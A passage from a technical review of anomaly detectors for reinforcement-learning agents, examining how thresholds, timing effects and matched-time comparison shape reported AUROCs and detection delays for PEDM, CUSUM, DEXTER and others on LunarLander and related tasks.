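| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | No |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | No |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | No |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | No |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.0 | No |

The faulty score is higher in 24 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96, but no faulty score is close to 9.0. A threshold of 2.0 would have triggered an alarm at the first step.

PEDM probably makes the problem worse by scoring each observation on the smallest squared error among its particles. With a single sensor and 1,000 particles with a standard deviation of 1, a reading 2 away from the predicted mean still has a particle very close to it, so its score is practically zero. A reading 10 away is far from every particle and scores about 46. If PEDM averaged the squared errors instead, the two scores would be 5 and 101 (worked out here). Using the minimum therefore shrinks the scores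 of slight deviations much more than those of the rare gross errors that set the threshold. The effect should be weaker for the lander's eight-number observations, because particles are sparser in more dimensions.

Haider and colleagues had already found the highest validation score to be an unreliable threshold. They compared it with the mean validation score, using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector flags most anomalous steps and few normal ones:

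| Threshold | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest normal score | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Mean normal score | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The validation data for each task came from five held-out episodes. HalfCheetah episodes have 1,000 steps, compared with 150 or 200 for the other tasks, so its validation data contained more peaks, and setting the threshold at the highest peak made it much too strict.

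Per episode, however, the threshold allows fairly frequent false alarms. If normal episodes are interchangeable, each of six is equally likely to contain the highest score, so a new normal episode has a one in six chance of exceeding the maximum of five held-out ones, however long the episodes are (derived here). An operator who wanted false alarms in only 1% of episodes would need a higher threshold, and PEDM would then take longer to detect the drift. The underlying difficulty is that a single large error in a normal episode scores higher than any one step of a gradual fault.

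A CUSUM that adds up PEDM's scores, after subtracting their normal average from each, could help. In the example, that average is 1.2, and the CUSUM on the faulty run would reach 5.6 after five steps. But the touchdown alone would add 7.8, so the scores would need a cap, like the one Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos use. With a cap of 3.0, the touchdown would add only 1.8. Neither OOD-RL-Bench nor its follow-up tests a CUSUM on PEDM's errors.

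### Fast alarms that may be false

The time-series detector's short delays are weak evidence that it detects faults quickly, because OOD-RL-Bench sets most of the other thresholds at a high percentile of the normal scores rather than the maximum, so normal scores can exceed them. On delayed observations, the detector's AUROC was 0.533, meaning its scores barely differed from normal. An alarm after 72.6 steps is therefore probably a false alarm that happened to come after the onset. CUSUM was the fastest detector when the dynamics changed for only one action, at 145.9 steps, although its AUROC there was 0.470.

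In the follow-up study, PEDM's threshold is the 95th percentile of normal scores, as it is for most of the other detectors. Over six environments and four anomalies, PEDM raised an alarm after 12.5 steps on average, compared with 38.9 for time-series features. In the first benchmark, its shortest average for any anomaly was 115.0 steps. The environments also differ, but the change of threshold probably explains most of the improvement.

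The four anomalies don't include the delay or the drift, so the 12.5 steps don't apply to gradual faults. About 5% of normal steps also exceed the threshold. If these false alarms were independent, the first would come after 20 steps on average, and practically every run of 334 steps would contain one (calculated here). In practice false alarms cluster, so the wait would be longer, but the threshold would still be unusable for an operator.

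The same issue affects the comparison between DEXTER and DEXTER+C. Nasvytis and colleagues report that adding CUSUM makes detection substantially faster. In the follow-up study, it lengthened the average delay from 46.4 to 131.8 steps. However, DEXTER's threshold was the 95th percentile of single-step scores, while DEXTER+C's was the 95th percentile of the episodes' highest totals, which gives DEXTER+C far fewer episodes with a false alarm. A fair comparison of delays would give both detectors the same false-alarm rate per episode.

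### What CUSUM added up

Mittag and his co-authors expected CUSUM to do best on sustained changes, but its average AUROC was 0.495. The likely reason is that it accumulated deviations in the sensor readings rather than prediction errors. According to the follow-up study, the detector adds up how far each sensor reading is from its normal mean, in both directions, and takes the largest total over all sensors.

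A lander's readings are far from their means for long stretches of a normal flight. Suppose the altitude falls at a constant rate during a descent of 200 steps. It starts 1.73 standard deviations above its mean and ends 1.73 below. Over the first half of the descent, the deviations add up to about 87. A fault that raised the altitude reading by 0.3 standard deviations would need about 290 steps to contribute as much (calculated here, without the allowance and decay that the detector also uses). The total therefore mostly reflects the flight path rather than the fault.

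Shuffling the readings can even reduce CUSUM's total, because values above and below the mean then alternate and cancel out. On shuffled LunarLander readings in the follow-up study, CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.390, so it tended to score faulty runs as more normal than fault-free ones.

As with the changepoint detectors on Reacher, a dynamics model would remove most of this normal movement. So the score of 0.495 is evidence against accumulating raw readings in a task with a lot of normal movement, but not against accumulating prediction errors.

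### Comparing the same timesteps

Mittag and his co-authors measured how much of an AUROC comes from timing alone by labelling every step after step 166 in fault-free runs as anomalous. A detector whose scores don't change systematically during a normal run would have an AUROC of 0.5. Six of the eight detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.81, including PEDM at about 0.68. Kernel density scored 0.376, which the two-sided rule of Nasvytis and colleagues would turn into 0.624.

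The benchmark's main results avoid this by using matched-time comparison. Each anomalous run has a matching fault-free run with the same random seed, and the AUROC compares the anomalous run's scores after onset with the fault-free run's scores at the same timesteps.

Suppose a detector's scores on a fault-free run are 1 and 2 early on and 3 and 4 later. In a second run, a fault starts halfway through but doesn't change the scores. Comparing the steps before and after the onset gives an AUROC of 1.0, because 3 and 4 are both higher than 1 and 2. Comparing the steps after the onset with the same steps of the fault-free run gives an AUROC of 0.5, with ties counted as half, because both sets of scores are 3 and 4.

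On LunarLander, this lowered the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539 and PEDM's from 0.935 to 0.874. Most of the Lyapunov detector's apparent success had come from timing, while PEDM kept most of its margin above the chance level of 0.5.

The experiments of Haider et al., Nasvytis et al. and Aljaafari et al. all compare steps before and after the onset within the same episode, so a trend in the normal scores can raise or lower their AUROCs. This matters most for moderate AUROCs. If PEDM's errors rose as much in the noisy control tasks as they do in LunarLander, timing alone would give it a higher AUROC than the 0.59 it averaged on ARNO. But its scores of 0.50 and 0.51 on Reacher with 2-step noise suggest there is little such trend in that task.

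The follow-up study repeated the test on fault-free runs in six environments. Eight of the 15 detectors separated early steps from late ones, including PEDM but not DEXTER or DEXTER+C. This weakens the suspicion that timing explains DEXTER's published results, although the six environments did not include Cartpole or Reacher. The study did not test DEEDEE.

Timing can also distort comparisons between detectors. In a pilot with one agent and no matched timesteps, giving a detector the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09. In the main test, with ten agents per environment and matched timesteps, the gain was 0.01.

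Matched-time comparison is also harder to interpret when the fault affects the flight. The two runs diverge after the onset, so at the same timestep one lander may be on the ground while the other is still in the air. A detector can then get credit for registering a different phase of the flight. That credit is partly deserved, since the fault caused the difference, but it doesn't show that the detector responds to the fault itself.

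An operator has no fault-free copy of the current run to compare against. The nearest practical substitute is to record the score's normal mean and spread at each timestep and measure how far the current score departs from them. In the follow-up study, this shortened the average detection delay by about 16 steps compared with using a single mean and spread for the whole run. It works only if normal runs follow roughly the same schedule.

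The follow-up study recommends ACTI-Forward, a detector that combines this correction with a one-step dynamics model. Its score rises when errors are either too large or too small, so it might detect the smaller errors that correlated noise seems to cause on ARNO Reacher. It also averages the last 20 scores. In a close variant that also predicts backwards in time, averaging 20 scores instead of using one raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. ACTI-Forward would probably still do badly on ARTS, because the averages would fluctuate more after the switch but keep the same mean.

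### One lander, one agent

OOD-RL-Bench's results come from one environment and one trained agent, with 20 runs per anomaly. The follow-up study repeated the LunarLander tests with ten agents and five severities. PEDM's AUROC was 0.733 on the delay and 0.729 on the drift, the highest of the 15 detectors on both. But its advantage on gradual faults depends on the task. On Breakout, PEDM scored 0.667 on gradual drift, compared with 0.847 for time-series features and 0.801 for DEXTER.

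Even the larger study has little evidence on delay and drift. Before testing any detector, the study checked whether a higher severity setting changed the data more. The delay passed this check only in LunarLander and Breakout, and the drift only in those two and Acrobot. In the other four environments, a longer delay sometimes changed the readings less than a shorter one. Three of these are walking or running robots, where a delay close to a full stride may make the readings resemble the true movement again. Acrobot's swinging links could have a similar effect.
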